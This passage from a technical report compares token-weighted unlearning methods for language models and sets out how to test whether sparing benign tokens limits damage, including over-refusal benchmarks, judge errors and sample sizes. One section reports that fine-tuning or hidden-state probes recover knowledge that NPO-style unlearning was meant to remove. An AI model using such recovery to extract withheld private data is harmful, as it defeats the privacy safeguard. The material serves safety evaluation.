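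SU's answers to forget-set questions are also a problem. When asked for an invented author's name, the n-gram version wrote a row of capital S's. A model that had never been trained on the author would guess a name, so the broken output reveals that the model has unlearned something.

In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) use ChatGPT to list the *unwanted words* in each question and answer, meaning those that directly answer the question. They count all other words as *general words*. Three runs on the same data produced similar lists, with an overlap of 0.87 to 0.91, where 1 means identical. For texts too long for ChatGPT, they hide each word in turn and count it as general if DistilBERT, a small language model, predicts it correctly. This method worked less well on TOFU.

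Tests on Llama-2-7B, with 5% of TOFU as the forget set, give some of the clearest evidence of the limits of masking. Forget quality here is the p-value from a statistical test that compares the model's outputs with those of a model trained without the forget set. A value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between them.

| Training | Forget quality | Utility | Forget quality with retain set | Utility with retain set |
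|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO on all words | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| NPO on unwanted words | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| TPO | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Utility was 0.76 before unlearning. Without a retain set, not penalizing the general words saved only a tenth of a point. Zhou and colleagues found that those words still became less likely during training, because the effect of penalizing the unwanted words spread to them.

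Their method, targeted preference optimization (TPO), counters this in two ways. It trains on the general words in the ordinary way, so the model has a reason to keep them. It also penalizes the unwanted words' raw scores instead of their probabilities:

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(z_i^{\text{ref}}-z_i^{\theta}\big)\Big)-\log\pi_\theta(\text{general words}\mid x),$$

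where $z_i$ is the score of the $i$-th of $m$ unwanted tokens. Penalizing raw scores limits squeezing, because it pushes only the penalized token's score directly. In the earlier example with four candidate words, the favourite would rise from 0.70 to 0.704 instead of 0.803. The loss does have a loophole, because a model can lower every score by the same amount without changing any probability.

The gains weren't uniform. For Llama-3.2-3B without a retain set, limiting NPO to unwanted words lowered forget quality from 0.63 to 0.02 and left utility near zero. On MUSE-News, where DistilBERT selected the words, TPO with retain training scored 54.7 on knowledge it should have forgotten, compared with 63.7 for the original model and 31.7 for a model trained without the articles to be forgotten.

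### Letting the model choose

A developer may not want to send private text to ChatGPT or train extra models. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, use the model's own uncertainty. After "her father was an", many jobs could follow, but after "worked as", the word "a" has little competition. Their method, entropy-guided token weighting (ETW), measures this with the entropy $H_i=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$ over all possible next tokens, and gives token $i$ of an $n$-token answer the weight

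$$\omega_i=\frac{n\,H_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}H_j}.$$

Each weight scales the gradient ascent on its token, and the weights average 1. The table shows forget quality, converted back to p-values, and the percentage of utility lost when a tenth of TOFU is the forget set.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B: forget quality | Utility lost | Llama-2-7B: forget quality | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.002 | 4.3% | below 0.001 | 1.3% |
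| NPO | 0.09 | 6.6% | 0.47 | 6.3% |
| ETW | 0.32 | 3.5% | 0.01 | 1.8% |

On the small model, ETW produced more forgetting than NPO and reduced utility less. On the larger model, ETW preserved more utility but failed the forgetting test, which NPO passed. Koh and colleagues chose each method's settings by the product of the two measures in the table, so the results may overstate how well all the methods work.

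They also tested the methods on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They tuned every method so that MMLU accuracy fell from 45% to about 35%. ETW then reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 53.0% to 36.5%, and NPO reduced it to 37.3%. Penalizing only named entities, which a standard language parser can find, also reduced it to 36.5% and did better than ETW on the cybersecurity questions.

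ETW is sensitive to the temperature, a number that flattens the probabilities before the entropy calculation. Higher temperatures worked better for larger forget sets. Flattening matters because memorization leaves little uncertainty in the model's predictions. Before unlearning, the 1B model gave the informative tokens an average probability of 0.957. Suppose that at each position in the leaked profile, one alternative takes all the remaining probability. A benign token at 0.9 then has an entropy of 0.33, and a memorized address token at 0.95 has 0.20, so ETW would give the benign tokens a weight of 1.04 and the address tokens only 0.64. The order could reverse if the address had many more alternatives, as a house number might.

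ATWU, short for alternating token-weighted unlearning, starts from the damage itself. Yüce and colleagues reason that a token belongs to the fact if a model can lose it and still do well on the retain set. Let $R(\theta)$ be the loss on the retain set, $R^\star$ its lowest value, $\ell_i(\theta)$ the forget loss on token $i$ and $\ell^{\min}$ the lowest value that a forget loss can take. The token's *retain conflict* is

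$$\kappa_i=\min_\theta\big[R(\theta)-R^\star+\ell_i(\theta)-\ell^{\min}\big].$$

The conflict is small for an invented author's name and large for "was an", which is also needed for the retain set. Calculating it directly would take a separate training run for every token, so ATWU learns a weight $g_i=\sigma(\langle w,h_i\rangle)$ from the token's hidden embedding $h_i$, using the same vector $w$ for all tokens. Training minimizes the retain loss plus the weighted forget losses. Two extra terms push each weight towards 0 or 1 and hold the average weight at a chosen share $\rho$.

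Yüce and colleagues prove that solving an exact version of this problem selects only fact tokens if the conflict cleanly separates them from the other tokens and $\rho$ isn't larger than their true share. The tokens in real sentences may not separate so cleanly.

The forget loss for each token is $p^{\beta}\log p$, and the final version also puts $g_i$ in the exponent. The loss is meant to fade as a token becomes unlikely, as in NPO, but separately for each token. As printed, it is lowest at $p=e^{-1/\beta}$. With $\beta=7$, the value used for TOFU, that is 0.87, which would leave a memorized token almost intact. The results show much stronger forgetting, so the training code may treat $p^\beta$ as a fixed weight, which is worth checking before copying the method.

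Ablations on the 1B model, run with an earlier version of the code, show that ATWU needs its extra parts. Without the term that fixes the average weight, the forgetting score was about 50, compared with 70.5 with the full method. Updating $w$ at every step instead of every fifth gave 31.3. Learning $w$ from the original model and then freezing it gave 35.0, because memorized text gives the scorer too little signal. ATWU avoids this problem, which also weakens ETW, by continuing to learn $w$ as the model forgets.

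### One sentence, four selections

One TOFU question asks what the parents of Carmen Montenegro, an invented author, do for a living. The answer begins "Carmen Montenegro's parents both had respectable professions" and adds that "her mother worked as a Waiter/Waitress, while her father was an Optometrist". Koh et al. and Yüce et al. both show how selectors mark this answer, and ChatGPT's instructions determine what TPO would do with it.

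| Selector | Words with the main penalty | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| SU | Large parts of the answer, including words unrelated to the jobs | No direct penalty |
| TPO | "Waiter/Waitress" and "Optometrist" | Training rewards it |
| ETW | "Wait" and "Opt", but also "both", "had" and "respectable" | A smaller penalty |
| ATWU | "Waiter/Waitress" and "Optometrist" | A small penalty |

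ETW concentrates its penalty on the first piece of each job title because the remaining pieces are easy to predict. Blocking "Opt" usually blocks the whole word. But the rest of the word has received little penalty, so the model may still complete it if a user types "Opt" and asks it to continue.

Even the exact selection doesn't confine the damage to facts about Carmen's parents. TOFU also includes the jobs of other authors' parents, and the model probably represents "her father was an" similarly for each author. Some of the penalty on "Optometrist" can therefore carry over to another author whose father was an optometrist.

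### Whether the selectors find the right words

Yüce and colleagues scored the selectors against the word lists that ChatGPT made for Zhou and colleagues. They used AUROC, the chance that a selector ranks a random fact token above a random other token from the same answer. Guessing gives 50%. ATWU reached 75%, so it still got one comparison in four wrong. ETW reached about 67%, and both versions of SU scored between 54% and 63%, not far from chance.

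The scores depend on who drew up the list. ETW scored at least 72% when Koh and colleagues used labels published with another method, SatImp, but only 58% when they had a fine-tuned model extract the key phrases. In the answer about Carmen's parents, the SatImp labels include "mother" and "father", which ChatGPT's instructions exclude.

Finding the right words is also only part of the task. The next table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B with 10% of TOFU as the forget set. The net score is forgetting minus damage to retained knowledge.

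| Selection | Forget loss | Forgetting | Retain damage | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gradient ascent | 37.8 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| None | NPO | 56.0 | 1.4 | 54.6 |
| None | Fading, per token | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| SU, language-model assistants | Gradient ascent | 31.3 | 4.1 | 27.2 |
| SU, n-gram assistants | Gradient ascent | 55.4 | 15.8 | 39.7 |
| ETW | Gradient ascent | 48.7 | 9.3 | 39.4 |
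| ATWU | Fading, per token | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |
| ChatGPT's word list | Gradient ascent | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 |
| ChatGPT's word list | Fading, per token | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 |

Compared with gradient ascent on every token, the word list alone added 15 points, the fading loss alone added 17, and the two together added 61. With gradient ascent, even the word list did no better than ETW or the n-gram version of SU, and plain NPO beat all three. A selector seems to help mainly when the loss also stops penalizing words the model has already unlearned.

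These results come from single runs and don't include TPO. ATWU also needs enough examples to learn from. With only two authors to forget, its net score on the 1B model was 29.5, compared with 40.7 for NPO and 72.2 for DPO. DPO trains towards a substitute answer, so it reintroduces a chosen response. Its advantage disappeared on larger forget sets.

Removing one known address is closer to the case with two authors. A text search can mark the address exactly, so the developer doesn't need a learned selector or an outside labeller. The developer could reasonably combine those marks with a fading loss and ordinary training on the rest of the profile, or use DPO with an edited profile as the chosen response.

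### Whether the fact is gone

Sparing the rest of the sentence doesn't seem to make the fact easier to recover, even though the words that lead up to it survive. Yüce and colleagues tested this by asking several paraphrases of each question, with and without examples from the retain set in the prompt, and grading the most revealing answer. On the 1B model, the average grade was 93.1 before unlearning, 41.0 after NPO and 14.5 after ATWU. ChatGPT's word list with the fading loss, which spares the most text, lowered the grade further.

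Exact-match tests can miss weaknesses that appear under paraphrasing. A method that penalizes only nouns nearly equalled ATWU on a test of whether the model could reproduce the original answer word for word, but its net score under paraphrasing was 35.4.

Fine-tuning is a harder test. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had unlearned news articles with NPO, SimNPO and other methods. After 75 steps of training on a small part of the forget set, much of the forgotten knowledge came back. They also trained small decoders to read answers from the models' hidden states. When asked for the year of a party, the NPO model answered 2004, but a decoder reading one of its later layers gave the correct year, 2005.

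None of the papers that introduced SU, TPO, ETW and ATWU reports such a fine-tuning attack. Like NPO, all four methods penalize what the model writes. They choose which words to penalize more carefully, but that gives no reason to expect the fact to disappear from the hidden states too. If outsiders can fine-tune the model, a developer shouldn't rely on any of these methods to keep an address secret.

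## Testing whether a remedy worked

A masked or weighted penalty can look better than plain DPO just because it is weaker. In Dutulescu and colleagues' runs, roughly halving the penalty on every token prevented most of DPO's collapse. To find out whether sparing benign text helped, a developer needs to compare runs that differ only in which tokens the penalty covers.

### Four runs from one checkpoint

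All four runs start from the same checkpoint and use the same pairs in the same order, with the same learning rate and number of updates. They all reward the chosen response. In the leaked profile, they penalize different tokens:

- **Chosen only:** none.
- **Full penalty:** all 200 tokens.
- **Harmful spans:** the 20 address tokens.
- **Random tokens:** 20 tokens from anywhere in the profile, preferably in one stretch, because the address is one stretch too.

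| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| Full penalty and chosen only | The whole effect of the penalty, wanted and unwanted |
| Harmful spans and full penalty | The effect of sparing benign text |
| Harmful spans and random tokens | Whether it matters that the labels point to the harm |
| Random tokens and chosen only | What a small penalty does wherever it falls |

A test of a remedy must train the models it compares on the same data. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with supervised learning and with ORPO, a method that rewards chosen responses and also penalizes rejected ones. The supervised Llama-3.1-8B refused 59.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and the ORPO version refused 34.4%. The data could explain this gap in over-refusal as easily as the penalty, because the supervised run used 16,000 harmless examples and 4,000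 safety examples, while ORPO used 11,179 preference pairs built from a safety dataset.

### Matching the strength of the penalty

A less probable token gets a larger push, so two penalties that cover the same number of tokens can differ in total strength. With the probabilities assumed at the start of the report (0.9 for benign tokens and 0.3 for address tokens), the full penalty applies 64 units of push and the harmful-span penalty applies 28. Penalizing twenty random tokens, about two of them from the address, would apply only 6.4 units. If the random-token run did less damage than the full penalty, the weaker push alone could explain the difference.

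The developer can match the runs by weighting the full penalty by 0.44 and the random-token penalty by 4.4, which brings all three penalties to 28 units. These weights hold only at the first step, so the developer should measure the size of each penalty's gradient throughout training and adjust the weights.

In DPO, the factor $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$ scales both the reward for the chosen response and the penalty on the rejected one. It shrinks at a different speed in each run, so the runs would also differ in how much they reward the chosen responses. To prevent this, the developer can record the factor for every pair during the full-penalty run and reuse those values in the other three. The developer should then repeat the best run with its normal loss, because that is how a deployed model would be trained.

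Comparing runs with equal push helps identify what causes the damage. To choose a method, it is more helpful to try several strengths for each run and compare the effects on the benign text once the address has become equally unlikely. The random-token run may never make the address that unlikely.

### What to measure

The log-probability of the whole rejected response doesn't show whether harmful or benign tokens became less likely. A fall of 40 could mean that each of the 20 address tokens lost 2, or that each of the 180 benign tokens lost about 0.22. The developer therefore needs separate per-token averages for benign and harmful spans, measured on pairs that were not used in training. Scoring the same public facts inside a safe profile also helps, because a fact that becomes less likely only after a leaked address does little harm.

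Razin and colleagues measure displacement by the average log-probability of the chosen responses in a dataset. A few large gains can hide many small losses in that average, so the share of chosen responses whose log-probability fell is also worth recording.

The probability that a model opens its response to a harmless prompt with a refusal can give early warning of over-refusal. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that Olmo-3-7B tended to refuse both harmful and harmless requests when made to begin with "I'm sorry". If the probability of that opening rises from 2% to 30% while a helpful opening remains the most likely, a test that always takes the most likely token will count no new refusals, but users who get sampled answers will see more of them.

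Sampled answers should then show how often the model complies with harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and whether it has lost general ability. Small capability tests can miss real losses. Nguyen and colleagues used 200 MMLU questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points at 60% accuracy.

The quality of the refusals needs its own score. A good refusal of the profile request would withhold the address, say so clearly and still offer the public facts. A model that produces only gibberish after a penalty also withholds the address, so it would pass a test that only counts harmful answers.

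### Three benchmarks

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten types, such as prompts containing words with a second, dangerous meaning. They then edited these slightly to make 200 unsafe prompts, for example by changing a question about killing a Python process into one about killing a person. Two of the ten types concern the privacy of public bodies and of fictional characters. Those 50 safe prompts come closest to the leaked profile, and models can respond to them differently than to the rest. GPT-4 fully refused 52% of the questions about fictional characters but only 6.4% of safe prompts overall. Three of the researchers labelled the responses by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which includes refusing first and then answering.

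For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automatically generated 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories. Mixtral 8x7B wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each one into five that should be harmless, and three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. A flagged rewrite could still enter the benchmark if the same three models judged Mistral-7B's answer to it safe. The benchmark also has a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that at least three strong models refused, and a separate set of 600 harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues detected refusals by keyword in the full set and with GPT-4 in the two smaller sets.

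*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests for the opposite failure, complying with unsafe requests. It has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and 20 rewordings of each, including slang, persuasion, ciphers and other languages. A response counts as fulfilment if it gives substantial help, even after an apology or a warning. Any other response, including nonsense, counts as a refusal. Results by category are more informative than the total because some requests are more dangerous than others. One category, for example, consists of requests for legal advice, which most models give.

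A developer needs both kinds of test. Cui and colleagues found that models that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open models. The two studies used different models and prompts, and neither result predicts how a particular change in training will affect a particular model.

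### Problems with the prompts

Some "harmless" prompts in OR-Bench are harmful. In *ORFuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to judge a tenth of the hard subset, and the majority considered about half of those prompts harmful. *DDOR* (2026) cites a prompt about making illicit funds look legitimate in financial records, and criticizes the filtering step that relies on Mistral-7B.

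A rise in refusals on the benchmark's hard subset may be partly an improvement, because some of the prompts in it may be harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of prompts were harmful before screening, about 1.8% of the accepted ones would be. That would be roughly 1,450 of the 80,000, more than the total number of prompts in the hard subset. The harmful prompts are likely to be concentrated in that subset, because it keeps prompts that several models refuse.

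Cui and colleagues, by contrast, consider XSTest too easy for newer models, and in the sample that Zhang and colleagues tested, three of five models refused none of its safe prompts. But it can still reveal damage from new training. Nguyen and colleagues saw high refusal rates on it in their runs.

Developers increasingly filter OR-Bench and XSTest. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for instance, uses 962 manually filtered OR-Bench prompts and 214 of XSTest's safe prompts. Filtering makes sense within one experiment but makes refusal rates hard to compare between papers. Papers can also use different denominators. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% of XSTest's safe prompts. That rate matches 19 refusals out of 450 prompts, but no whole number of refusals out of the 250 safe prompts. They seem to have divided by the safe and unsafe prompts together, in which case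 the true rate is 19 out of 250, or 7.6%.

### Problems with the judges

String matching, which searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", is common and takes little compute. In Röttger and colleagues' tests, it classified GPT-4's answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began by expressing sympathy. It overestimated GPT-4's refusal rate on safe prompts, giving 13.2% compared with 8.4% by hand (counting partial refusals), and underestimated the rate for Llama 2 with its original system prompt, giving 48.4% instead of 59.6%. The size and direction of the error depend on how a model phrases its responses, which safety training changes.

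Trained classifiers do better than string matching but make their own errors. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the classifier WildGuard agreed with human labels on 96.3% of XSTest responses, and string matching on 90.0%. In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) searched a large training corpus for responses that failed to fulfil the request, a broader category than refusals. Of the responses that people had identified as failures, XSTest's phrase list found 5.4% and WildGuard found 94.1%. But across the corpus, WildGuard flagged seven times as many responses as Glass and Miron's own judge flagged in all five of its passes. That judge was also inconsistent, since more than half of the responses it flagged in any one pass did not get the same label in all five.

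Judges often err by labeling an answer as a refusal. In a 50-response check in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), all five disagreements with the human majority were of this kind. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that a screen checked against human labels rejected 36.5% of a judge's refusal labels across 26 models.

Harmful compliance is harder to judge than over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas's two judges agreed closely on refusals of harmless prompts, but their correlation on harmful compliance was only 0.36. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate on a hate speech benchmark was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. To choose a judge for SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues compared candidates against 7,040 human labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B scored 0.81, GPT-4o scored 0.79 and keyword matching scored 0.37.

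Judges can also decline to answer. *JudgeSense* (2026) describes one that declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test. In Röttger and colleagues' study, GPT-4 refused to label 11 responses because they were so harmful. The researchers counted these responses as compliance, but a script that dropped them would have made the least safe model look safer.

A judge's errors distort a comparison between runs most when the error rates differ from run to run. Suppose a judge catches 90% of refusals and wrongly flags 5% of answers as refusals. If two models' true refusal rates are 6% and 9%, the measured rates would be 10.1% and 12.7%, which slightly understates the difference. Now suppose both true rates are 6%, but one model has learned to open its answers with sympathy, so the judge wrongly flags 8% of them. The measured rates would be 10.1% and 12.9%, even though the models refuse equally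 often.

### How many prompts are enough

Suppose refusals of XSTest's 250 safe prompts rise from 6% with the chosen-only run to 9% with the full penalty. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06\times0.94}{250}+\frac{0.09\times0.91}{250}}\approx0.024,$$

or 2.4 points. A 95% interval runs from a fall of about 1.6 points to a rise of about 7.6, so the test doesn't establish any change. Detecting a true rise of this size four times out of five would take about 1,200 prompts per run.

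Comparing each run with a single interval can mislead, because each run's result is uncertain too. Nguyen and colleagues report a refusal rate of 6.0% for Llama-3.1-8B before training, with an interval from 3.2% to 8.8%. A second result of 9% lies just outside that interval, but the underlying rates may still be the same.

Both runs answer the same prompts, however, and the independent calculation ignores this. Some prompts are easy for every model and others tempt every model to refuse. A paired comparison removes that shared variation by counting only the prompts where the runs differ. If $b$ prompts are newly refused and $c$ newly answered among $n$ prompts, the difference is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

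$$\frac1n\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If refusals rise from 15 to 23, or 3.2 percentage points, the strength of the evidence depends on how many prompts changed in each direction. The last column gives the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if each changed prompt were equally likely to become a refusal or stop being one.

| Newly refused | Newly answered | Standard error | Chance of such a split |
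|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1.1 points | 0.8% |
| 12 | 4 | 1.6 points | 8% |
| 18 | 10 | 2.1 points | 18% |

Only the first row is strong evidence of a change. Pairing also makes human checking practical, because a person can label both responses to every prompt where the judge's labels differ, without knowing which run produced them. Labeling responses to a sample of the other prompts will show whether the judge missed changes.

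Pairing doesn't account for random variation in training. Two copies of the same run with different random seeds may also disagree on a dozen prompts, so each of the four runs needs to be repeated with several seeds. A larger benchmark won't remove this variation or correct wrongly labelled prompts.

### From pattern to next test

The table assumes that the runs have matched penalties and that the differences hold across seeds.

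| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Benign spans lose probability with the full penalty but not with harmful spans only | The direct penalty on benign text | Check whether sampled answers omit the same facts |
| Benign spans lose probability with both, but not with chosen only | The penalty spreads from the harmful spans, or squeezing | Reduce the penalty as those spans become unlikely |
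| Harmful spans and random tokens give similar results | The labels miss the harm, or location matters little | Check labels by hand, then try a uniform lower weight |
| Refusals of harmless prompts rise in all four runs | The prompts or the wording of the chosen refusals | Add closely matched harmless prompts or vary the refusals |
| Refusals of harmless prompts rise only with the full penalty | The penalty on helpful wording | Spare only openings such as "Here is a profile of" |
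| Harmful compliance falls along with general ability | The model may be writing nonsense | Read the answers and score the refusals |
| The judge finds a change that human labels don't | The model's phrasing has changed | Replace the judge and score every run again |
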